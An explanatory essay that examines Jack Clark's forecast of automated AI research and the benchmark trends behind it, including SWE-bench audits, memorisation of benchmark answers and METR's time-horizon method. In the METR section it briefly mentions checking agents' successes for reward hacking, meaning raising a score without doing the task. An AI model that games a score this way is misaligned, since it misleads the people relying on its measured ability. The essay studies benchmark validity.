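# Extrapolating AI capability trends across coding, fine-tuning, kernel design and paper replication benchmarks

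## How benchmark trends are combined into one forecast

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers test each new model on many of the same benchmarks, so popular ones soon have months or years of scores, which forecasters extrapolate. Some forecasters look at the score histories of many benchmarks together, covering tasks from fixing software bugs to rerunning the experiments in published papers. They infer one general trend from the whole collection, often towards automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human involvement.

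The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In the May 2026 issue of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 455*, he put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 60%. He drew most of his evidence from public benchmark results, so the forecast depends heavily on how one interprets them.

### What goes into a score

SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, is a typical benchmark. Favaro and Clark (2026) describe it in *When AI builds itself*, an account of AI development at Anthropic. A model receives an open-source codebase and a real bug report, and has to change the code to fix the bug and pass the project's own tests. Those tests run automatically, so a program can decide whether the model succeeded, but no program can decide in the same way whether a research question was worth asking. This difference matters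 for forecasting because developers can train models directly on tasks that a program can mark, and scores on those tasks may rise faster than general ability.

Most benchmarks relevant to AI research test agents, which are AI models that use tools, such as a command line, to finish a task in steps. On CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code behind a published paper, installs the software it needs, runs it, and searches the output for answers to a list of questions. A language model on its own only produces text, so to act it needs a scaffold, the software that runs it in a loop and gives it tools and memory. The score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes tests on AscendGYM, a benchmark for speeding up programs on Huawei's chips. The scaffold Claude Code produced the best absolute scores, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did well in a different scaffold,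 Codex. A higher score a year later can come from a better model, a better scaffold, or both.

A score also means little without a human baseline, which is a measure of how people do on the same tasks. Baselines vary widely in kind. For PostTrainBench, where agents fine-tune small language models (train existing models further to improve them at chosen tasks), the baseline is the score of versions that professional teams had already fine-tuned and released. For an Anthropic test of training speed, the baseline is the four to eight hours a researcher would need to make the code run four times as fast. On FrontierML, a newer benchmark of 21 machine learning tasks on which agents can spend money on data and computing, Clark reports that a human researcher gained 66.1 points with $200 to spend and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 58.8.

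A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates one system from another. The ceiling is usually somewhat below 100% because some tasks contain mistakes. Clark's example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures in which about 6% of the validation labels are wrong or ambiguous, and he treats 93.9% on SWE-bench as saturation for the same reason. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that the field often then retires the benchmark and replaces it with a harder one. The old series of scores ends, and a new one starts near the bottom of a different scale. A trend longer than two or three years therefore has to combine several benchmarks. Methods for doing this range from statistical models to simply looking at all the trends at once, as Clark does.

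### The argument

Clark does not number his steps. Laid out in order, they run roughly like this:

1. AI development consists of identifiable skills, such as writing code, reproducing published results, fine-tuning models, making programs run efficiently on chips, and managing other workers.
2. Benchmarks sample these skills.
3. Scores are rising on all of them, and quickly.
4. Every benchmark has flaws, but the flaws of single benchmarks matter less than the trend of the aggregate.
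5. Most progress in AI comes from engineering, and only a little from rare insight.
6. AI systems will therefore probably be able to carry out AI research by themselves soon.

The division into skills is fairly easy to accept. Researchers spend much of their week cleaning data, reading it and launching experiments. Clark points out that each of these takes a person perhaps a few hours, and current models can manage tasks of that length. It is less clear whether benchmarks sample the skills evenly. A skill that nobody has found a way to score has no benchmark, so the forecast would not reflect slow progress on it.

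Clark's method depends mainly on the flaws of individual benchmarks averaging out. He calls his approach a "mosaic" and tells readers to assume that he knows the drawbacks of each piece. The idea has a sound statistical basis. Suppose the rise in score on benchmark *i* is *a* + *c* + *eᵢ*, where *a* is the real gain in ability, *c* is an error that all the benchmarks share, and *eᵢ* is an error specific to that benchmark, such as one caused by a batch of faulty tasks. The average rise over *n* benchmarks is then *a* + *c* plus the average of the *eᵢ*. If the specific errors are independent and centred on zero, their average shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but adding benchmarks does not reduce *c*. Almost all of Clark's benchmarks consist of checkable tasks, and if models improve faster on these than on other work, that difference is part of *c*.

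Clark argues from the history of AI that paradigm-shifting ideas come only occasionally. His examples are the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each input. In between, people scale up a working system's data or computing power, see what breaks, engineer a fix and scale it again. Clark thinks a system with no originality could improve itself by repeating this process, though more slowly than one with new ideas. Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher, expects models to take over junior research work but not the taste and creativity needed to choose a direction, according to The Decoder's summary of his reply to Clark's essay in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

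Besides benchmarks, Clark points to companies' stated goal of automating research. OpenAI had set a target of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had just raised $500 million to automate research. He expects some progress because so much capital is behind the attempt.

### The scores behind it

These are the first and latest scores that Clark cites in the essay, with the systems that achieved them.

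| Benchmark | Task | First score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix real bugs in open-source software | about 2% (Claude 2, late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview, by May 2026) |
| METR time horizon | Complete software and research tasks; the score is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time | about 30 seconds (GPT-3.5, 2022) | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, 2026) |
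| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | about 21.5% (GPT-4o, September 2024) | 95.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Build machine learning systems for 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle | 16.9% (o1, October 2024) | 64.4% (Gemini 3, February 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Fine-tune small language models | no earlier score given | 25–28% (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, April 2026), against 51% for the human baseline |
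| Anthropic's training-speed test | Speed up the code that trains a small language model | 2.9 times as fast (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | 52 times as fast (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| Kernel design, several benchmarks | Write small programs that carry out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, efficiently on a particular chip | no trend | no trend |

Clark treats kernel design as an exception because none of its benchmarks is popular enough to make progress over time easy to model. He lists research projects instead, including Meta's use of language models to generate kernels for its own infrastructure. He adds that kernels suit AI unusually well because a program can verify the result. PostTrainBench has a recent score but no earlier one to compare it with. Only the other five rows show a rise, so "scores are rising on all of them" is a slight overstatement.

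All five measures rose steeply, and they come from different organisations using different kinds of task, but they have no common unit. The time horizon grew by a factor of about 1,400 in four years and the training speed-up by a factor of 18 in one, while percentage scores cannot rise above 100. Clark does not convert the measures to one scale or weight them. His 60% probability is a judgement based on the whole collection, and he gives no calculation that derives it from the scores.

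It is also the judgement of someone with a stake in the subject. The latest scores in four of the five rising rows come from Claude models, and Anthropic reports the results of the training-speed test. Writing in *Fortune* that June, Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while urging an industry-wide pause in AI development. The commercial interest might incline Clark to see rapid progress, though calling for a pause does not obviously serve that interest. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) openly describes himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and an agent behind it. His stake does not make the public scores wrong, but it is a reason to look more carefully at the steps that rely on judgement rather than measurement.

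### Why 30% and then 60%

Clark did not expect automated AI research in 2026. He gave it a 30% chance by the end of 2027 and about a 60% chance by the end of 2028, leaving about 40% for later dates or never. These figures imply that if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, the chance of it happening in 2028 is 30 in 70, or roughly 43%.

Clark attributes the gap between the two years to creativity. He thinks AI research needs some unorthodox ideas to move forward, and in May he had not seen AI systems produce them in any major way. His evidence was thin and mixed. Mathematicians had used a system based on Google's Gemini on around 700 open Erdős problems and got 13 solutions, one of which they tentatively judged to be of somewhat broader interest. But nothing more impressive had replaced Move 37, AlphaGo's startling move in a 2016 game of Go, as the standard example of machine insight in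 ten years, and Clark counted that as a weak sign against his own forecast. He also allowed that mathematics and computer science might be unusually open to AI invention, in which case successes there would be little evidence of what AI could do in other fields.

Clark writes that if automated AI research has not appeared by the end of 2028, the current technological paradigm will have turned out to have some fundamental deficiency, and people will have to invent a way past it. This is a clear test of the whole forecast, but it comes late, and he names no benchmark result that would lower his estimate before then. The commitment is also stricter than his 60% estimate requires, since an event with that probability fails to happen 40% of the time.

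The essay describes the forecast event in two ways. At the start, it is a system powerful enough that it "could plausibly" build its own successor. Near the end, it is a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that can train a successor version of itself, which is easier to observe. Clark separately expected a proof of concept with a smaller, cheaper model within a year or two. A small model that trains its replacement in 2027 would fulfil that expectation but would not settle the 60% forecast.

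Clark has moved his date forward since May. In August, in *Import AI 469*, Clark (2026) guessed that AI would match people by mid-2027 on DiG-bench, a set of games that test whether a system can discover undocumented things about an unfamiliar situation, and that self-improvement would begin in earnest at that point. In October, in *Import AI 476*, Clark (2026) wrote that he now thought full recursive self-improvement, his term for AI that builds its own successors, was more likely to become possible in 2027; he had previously favoured 2028. He gave no new percentage. His reasons were a run of creative-seeming AI breakthroughs in mathematics and a benchmark called TasteVal.

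*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them when the research problem is already fixed. Its main measure is how much compute a model's experiments use to reach a human expert's score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and the efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Measured by the quality of the final result, however, the same models showed no acceleration, with a doubling time of 14.6 months. Clark quoted the three-month figure. The models also did not have to choose a problem worth studying or train a new AI system, as Exame pointed out in *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026). TasteVal does provide evidence on the ability that Clark had found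 missing in May. But the revised forecast rests partly on one measure from one benchmark of eight tasks, so it is less protected against the flaws of single benchmarks than the mosaic was meant to make it.

### Three conclusions that readers run together

The essay claims that AI does well on the benchmark tasks, that it can do most AI engineering, and that it can build its successor. Readers can easily merge these claims into a single impression of rapid progress, but each needs different evidence.

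The scores show fairly directly that AI does well on the benchmark tasks. They may be off by a few percentage points, and some solutions may have leaked into a model's training data, but a rise from 2% to 93.9% is large enough to allow for such errors.

Clark thinks there is a very convincing case that AI can already automate vast swathes of AI engineering, "perhaps the entirety" of it. Benchmark results support this only if the tasks resemble the work. But a benchmark task comes with a stated goal and a settled scoring method, and engineers in a company often have to work out both. Favaro and Clark concede that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and turn to Anthropic's internal records. Nolan reported that Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. By September, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model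 research and development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), where "leading" meant that it could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. These figures support the claim that AI does a large and growing share of the engineering, but they come from the company that sells Claude.

No row of the table tests whether AI can build its successor. That would require deciding what the next model should be, choosing among research directions, allocating a very large computing budget to a few long training runs and judging whether the result was better. Clark is more careful here than many summaries of the essay, and says it is not yet clear how much of AI research, as distinct from engineering, AI can automate. In June, Favaro and Clark wrote that "we are not there yet" on recursive self-improvement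 and that it was not inevitable.

The closest outside look at the question came in November 2026 from METR, the research organisation behind the time-horizon measure, after eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's benchmark scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that its index covers easily verified tasks and might overstate the real improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,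 so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

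## Coding on SWE-bench

SWE-bench scores rose from about 2% to 93.9% in two and a half years, the largest percentage rise in Clark's collection. Several groups have since re-examined the tasks to check what the scores measure.

### How a bug report becomes a task

Most open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where users report bugs in posts called issues. A developer writes a fix, usually with new tests, and submits it as a pull request. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge it into the code. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into benchmark tasks. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the test files. They then ran each project's tests with and without the fix, and kept only the pull requests in which the fix made at least one failing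 test pass. That left 2,294 tasks.

The model gets the issue and the unfixed codebase, which averages about 438,000 lines, but not the tests. A grading program applies the model's change and runs two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

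One SWE-bench task comes from Sphinx, a program that builds documentation from comments in source code. A user reported that Sphinx formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on, and pasted in the lines that looked responsible. Jimenez and colleagues gave the issue to SWE-Llama, a model they had fine-tuned for this kind of work, together with the files that the real fix had changed. SWE-Llama edited the right function, but its version behaved as if the setting were always on, while the developers' fix checks the setting first. The model failed the task because one test builds the documentation with the setting off, and the result didn't match the expected output. The error was real and would have affected any user with the setting off.

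### From 2% to 93.9%

The first and last scores in Clark's series come from different task sets and set-ups. Claude 2 scored 1.96% on all 2,294 tasks, and it could not open files or run code. A keyword search picked out files that looked relevant, and the model read them and wrote a patch (a list of changes to the code). Even with room for 27,000 tokens (word fragments), the search missed every file that needed changing in almost half of the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, its score rose to 4.8%. When they cut those files down to the lines around the real edit, it rose to 5.9%, triple the original score.

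Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, worked as an agent on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that OpenAI released in August 2024. Its 93.9% is an average over five trials, according to the system card, Anthropic's accompanying report on the model's tests and risks. Verified also excludes many flawed tasks, which raises scores without any change in the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 original tasks, and OpenAI removed those with vague descriptions or tests that could fail a correct fix.

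A fairer starting point is SWE-agent, an early scaffold that let a model work on the code directly. It resolved 12.5% of the original tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as evidence that the interface can matter as much as the model. With SWE-agent as the starting point, the rise shrinks only from 92 percentage points to 81, but the growth factor falls from 48 to less than 8. The splice therefore barely affects the claim that scores rose enormously, but it greatly distorts any growth rate calculated from the two ends, because much of the early growth came from giving models a better way to work.

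Scores on Verified alone form a more reliable series, though scaffolds still vary within it. In early 2025 the best models solved 40–52% of the tasks, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). OpenAI put the record at 74.9% in summer 2025 and 80.9% in February 2026. Mythos Preview reached 93.9% that April. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5, scored 95.5% in June, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' documents.

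Oddly, scores rose 6 points in six months and then 13 points in the next two. Many people had taken the slowdown for saturation. In a LessWrong discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, one commenter admitted that they had left an analysis of the benchmark unpublished because scores seemed to level off well below 100%, and that they had doubted 93.9% was possible.

### Tasks that should be nearly impossible

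In February, OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found that 59.4% of these tasks had flaws in the tests or the description serious enough to make the task extremely difficult or impossible, even for a person.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was narrow tests, which accept only one particular implementation. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution that gives the function another name crashes before the tests start. Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for behaviour missing from the task description. For example, a pull request to the algebra library SymPy fixed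 three problems with one function, and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of tasks had other faults.

These percentages make the later scores hard to explain. 59.4% of the 138 tasks is 82, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could pass those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, just above the 80.9% record at the time of the audit. Mythos Preview failed about 30 tasks per run. Even if all of those were flawed, it passed at least 51 tasks that the auditors had thought close to impossible, and Mythos 5 passed at least 59.

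The audit may have been too harsh. "Extremely difficult" does not mean impossible, and o3 may have solved some tasks that it did not solve consistently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, estimated that only 5–10% of tasks in Verified are flawed, which would allow a fair score of 90–95%. It argued this partly on the grounds that maintainers had merged every fix in the set. But a merged fix can still come with tests that unfairly reject other fixes, which is the flaw OpenAI's engineers were looking for. METR's evidence counts more strongly against the audit. METR had maintainers review AI-written patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues, and they found a wrongly failed patch for only one issue. Those patches came from ordinary tasks and weaker models, though, so most of them probably failed because they were wrong.

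Better models may also be better at guessing what a test requires. OpenAI concedes that some might guess the name `get_annotation`, and a thorough engineer who opened the SymPy function to fix one bug could well notice the other two. This would be a real skill, though slightly different from the one the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Another concern is contamination, the presence of tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. It can happen even if no one trains on the benchmark itself, because the 12 projects are public and popular, and developers train models on a great deal of public code. Each fix appears in the original pull request and usually in later versions of the same file, and release notes may describe it. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues compared scores on issues from before 2023 with scores on later ones and found little difference for most models, which they considered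 encouraging.

OpenAI's audit was much less encouraging. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the solution, and had it question three other models over 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. A judge model rated how much they revealed, and OpenAI checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the answer. Given a fragment of an issue from the web framework Django, GPT-5.2 wrote the exact two-line fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from another task word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix from only its ID number.

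OpenAI published these as examples and did not count how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized. They prove that contamination exists but give little indication of how many points it adds. A better clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not specify. GPT-5.2 added the parameter after noting in its written reasoning that Django had introduced one around version 4.1. An experienced Django developer might also know this now, but nobody fixing the bug at the time could have.

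Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview for memorization and reached a milder conclusion. A Claude model compared every patch with the real fix and estimated the probability that the solution came from memory, looking for signs such as copied code where other approaches would have worked. A second, rule-based check searched for copied comments. If either check flagged any model's attempt at a task, Anthropic removed that task for all models and rescored them, repeating the process at every level of strictness. At its reference setting, the filter removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points. On Verified, the lead had been 13.1 points, so most of it remained. Anthropic also cites similar gains on internal benchmarks that appear in no training data, and concludes that memorization does not explain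 the improvement.

That is good evidence that the newer model is better than the older one, but weaker evidence about the 93.9% itself. When Anthropic put the flagged tasks back, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about level, and Anthropic accepts that this is consistent with a model that had memorized some of the harder problems. The filter also looks for copied text, so it would probably miss a model that remembers only that a function is called `get_annotation` and passes a narrow test with code that is otherwise its own. A mixture of memory and good guessing seems the most likely explanation for the 51 tasks, and no published figure separates the two.

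SWE-bench Verified scores above roughly 84% are very hard to interpret. The rise to that level still shows that models went from fixing a few of the benchmark's bugs, which come from well-known Python libraries, to fixing most of them. Most of the jump from 80.8% to 93.9%, which looks like a sudden acceleration, falls in the range where the benchmark is least reliable.

### SWE-bench Pro

Deng and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro to fix these weaknesses. Its tasks are bigger than those in Verified, where 161 of the 500 require changing only one or two lines. Every Pro task requires changing at least ten, and the average solution changes 107 lines across four files. The 1,865 tasks come from 41 codebases. They made 731 tasks public, held back 858 to test for overfitting later, and took the other 276 from the private code of start-ups. For the public and held-back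 tasks, they chose projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, hoping that AI companies would avoid training on such code. They also told the model which function and class names the tests expected, to avoid cases like pylint's.

Even so, scores on the public tasks have risen quickly. The table compares them with scores on Verified, using Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 and R&D World's for the rest.

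| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |

The starting point of this series is as uncertain as that of the original. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page lists the top models at around 23%, but Deng and colleagues report 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and more than 41% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both of which were already available when the benchmark came out. Such a large gap between models of the same period suggests that the test set-up changed. The gain up to June 2026 is 57 points from the lower figure or 37 from the higher one.

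Contamination seems milder in Pro. OpenAI's February probe found some cases, but they were rarer, and no model could recite a complete fix. Anthropic also saw some signs of memorization in Pro. *How good is Mythos?* places Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the trend on Pro, its best result, but names memorization as a reason for doubt. Agents can also look up answers. A codebase normally includes a log of its past changes, and if the test setup leaves the real fix in that log, an agent can find it there. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes how the developers of a scientific AI model changed Pro's official test environment to prevent this.

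The private start-up code is the best check, since no model should have seen it. GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public tasks but 15.7% on the private ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% and 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of commercial codebases. The models' familiarity with the public codebases could equally explain it, and the two explanations are hard to separate without public and private tasks matched for difficulty. The scores of around 80% are for the public tasks only.

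OpenAI recommended Pro in February as the replacement for Verified, then audited it too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher examined these and judged 200 to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and this review put the number at 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were still too strict, despite the precautions of Deng and colleagues. The auditors also found tests that check so little that an incomplete fix can pass, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark.

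A high score is less surprising when some tests are too easy to pass. Of the 249 tasks the engineers judged broken, roughly 69 had weak tests, which leaves about 180 that should be unfairly hard. Mythos 5 failed about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 36 of those 180. The equivalent minimum on Verified was 59 of 82. The Pro scores are therefore easier to believe, though some of the passes are probably for unfinished work. OpenAI was not a neutral judge, since GPT-5.5 trailed the leading Claude models on Pro by more than 20 points. But it had been just as critical of Verified, which it had created itself.

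Testers have been moving from SWE-bench to other benchmarks. In September 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) explained GPT-6 Astra's place in its coding index by citing results from Terminal-Bench, SWE-Atlas and DeepSWE. Anyone who wants to continue the SWE-bench curve into 2027 will again have to join it to results from another benchmark.

### Code that passes and code that maintainers want

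Most of the flaws OpenAI found cause good code to fail. METR instead looked for code that passes the tests but that a project would reject. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. The changes covered 95 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change, and they either accepted it or asked for revisions, as they would in their normal work.

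Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the adjusted score was 24 points below the benchmark score, compared with a gap of 35 points without the adjustment.

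Some of the rejections were about style or a project's conventions. Others were more serious because the change broke something else or did not fix the bug. Jimenez and colleagues had already noticed related problems in the earliest SWE-bench results in 2023. Models wrote primitive code that solved the exact problem and made little use of the surrounding codebase, while human fixes often headed off future problems too. In METR's sample, the later Claude models improved mainly in code quality.

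METR qualifies this finding because the models had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas a human developer normally revises a change after review. Better instructions might have removed many of the complaints. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they usually rely on. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind Mythos Preview.

For forecasting, it matters more whether the gap is growing. If maintainers' acceptance rises as fast as the test score but stays below it, the benchmark's slope is right and useful AI coding arrives somewhat later than the score suggests, but if acceptance rises more slowly, the slope is also wrong. METR estimated that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5, which is not quite significant at the usual 5% level. With only the models that held the record at their release,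 the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the difference was reversed. The study therefore shows a large gap but doesn't establish whether it is growing.

Newer models have not closed this gap. Senior SWE-Bench, a separate benchmark from the company Snorkel, gives each model a basic score for working code and a "tasteful" score that also takes design into account. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had a basic score of 46.5% and a tasteful score of 29.1% in July 2026. GPT-5.5 had the highest basic score of the four models listed, 56.8%, but the lowest tasteful score, 15.9%, so a forecaster who followed only the basic scores would have ranked it first.

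## Coding tasks measured by length

METR's time horizon measures ability by how long tasks take humans, so it has no fixed maximum like the 100% on SWE-bench. It is attractive for extrapolation because it covers tasks that take anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. But the horizon is a statistical estimate, and by early 2026 the best models were failing too few of METR's tasks for it to be precise.

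### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks that a program can score. The 66 shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven are eight-hour machine learning problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

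The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task, *t*, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.
2. Each AI agent attempts every task about eight times, and each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the agent has to reach a threshold that represents human performance.
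3. For each agent, a logistic curve relates the probability of success, *p*, to the logarithm of task length: *p* = σ(*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The fit chooses the values of *h* and *β* that best match the runs.
4. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because a task of length *h* makes the bracket zero and σ(0) is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

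Suppose an agent has *h* = 60 minutes and *β* = 0.6. The curve predicts 65% success on 30-minute tasks, 35% on two-hour tasks and 23% on four-hour tasks. For 80% success, the expression inside σ has to equal about 1.39, so the hour must be halved 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 times, which gives a task of about 12 minutes. This fivefold gap is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

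A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the estimates, explains that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours at the time, always solved about a third of the tasks around that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times, and its staff check suspicious successes for reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the intended task.

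### From seconds to hours

The horizon rose from about 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Between the last two, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. These points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so growth has been roughly exponential. Kwa and colleagues, whose data ended in early 2025, estimated a doubling time of 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

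They trust this slope more than any single horizon. If the suite's tasks are unusually easy for their lengths, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which moves the line up without making it steeper.

In early 2026, METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The doubling time is often said to have fallen from seven months to about four. About half of that fall comes from leaving out the early models, and the other half from changing the tasks. On the old tasks, METR got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019 and 165 days for models released since 2023. On the new tasks, the figure since 2023 was 131 days. The new suite made the trend steeper because it lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new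 tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Both suites show some acceleration. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones, though these figures are based on fewer models. The size of the acceleration depends a good deal on the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspect the SWE-bench time estimates, which assume an engineer who already knows the codebase, are too low for the easier tasks.

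A horizon can also rise quickly without much gain in ability. The standard method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 models without this assumption. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and that outside this range it rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the doublings since 2023 probably required little gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

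### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate a horizon precisely, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model usually solves and plenty that it usually fails. The table shows how the estimates changed as the hard tasks ran out. The first five rows are METR's estimates at the launch of Time Horizon 1.1, and the last is the figure for Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

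| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 12.5 |

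The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, that is nearly 16 months of progress, which is too wide to tell whether the model was ahead of or behind the trend. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the result to something like 8 or 20 hours. Becker remembered the estimate as about 14.5 hours, and the difference may come from a curve-fitting mistake that METR had corrected in March.

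The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR measured how long people take on only five of them and estimated the rest. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers could leave their jobs for long enough to do one.

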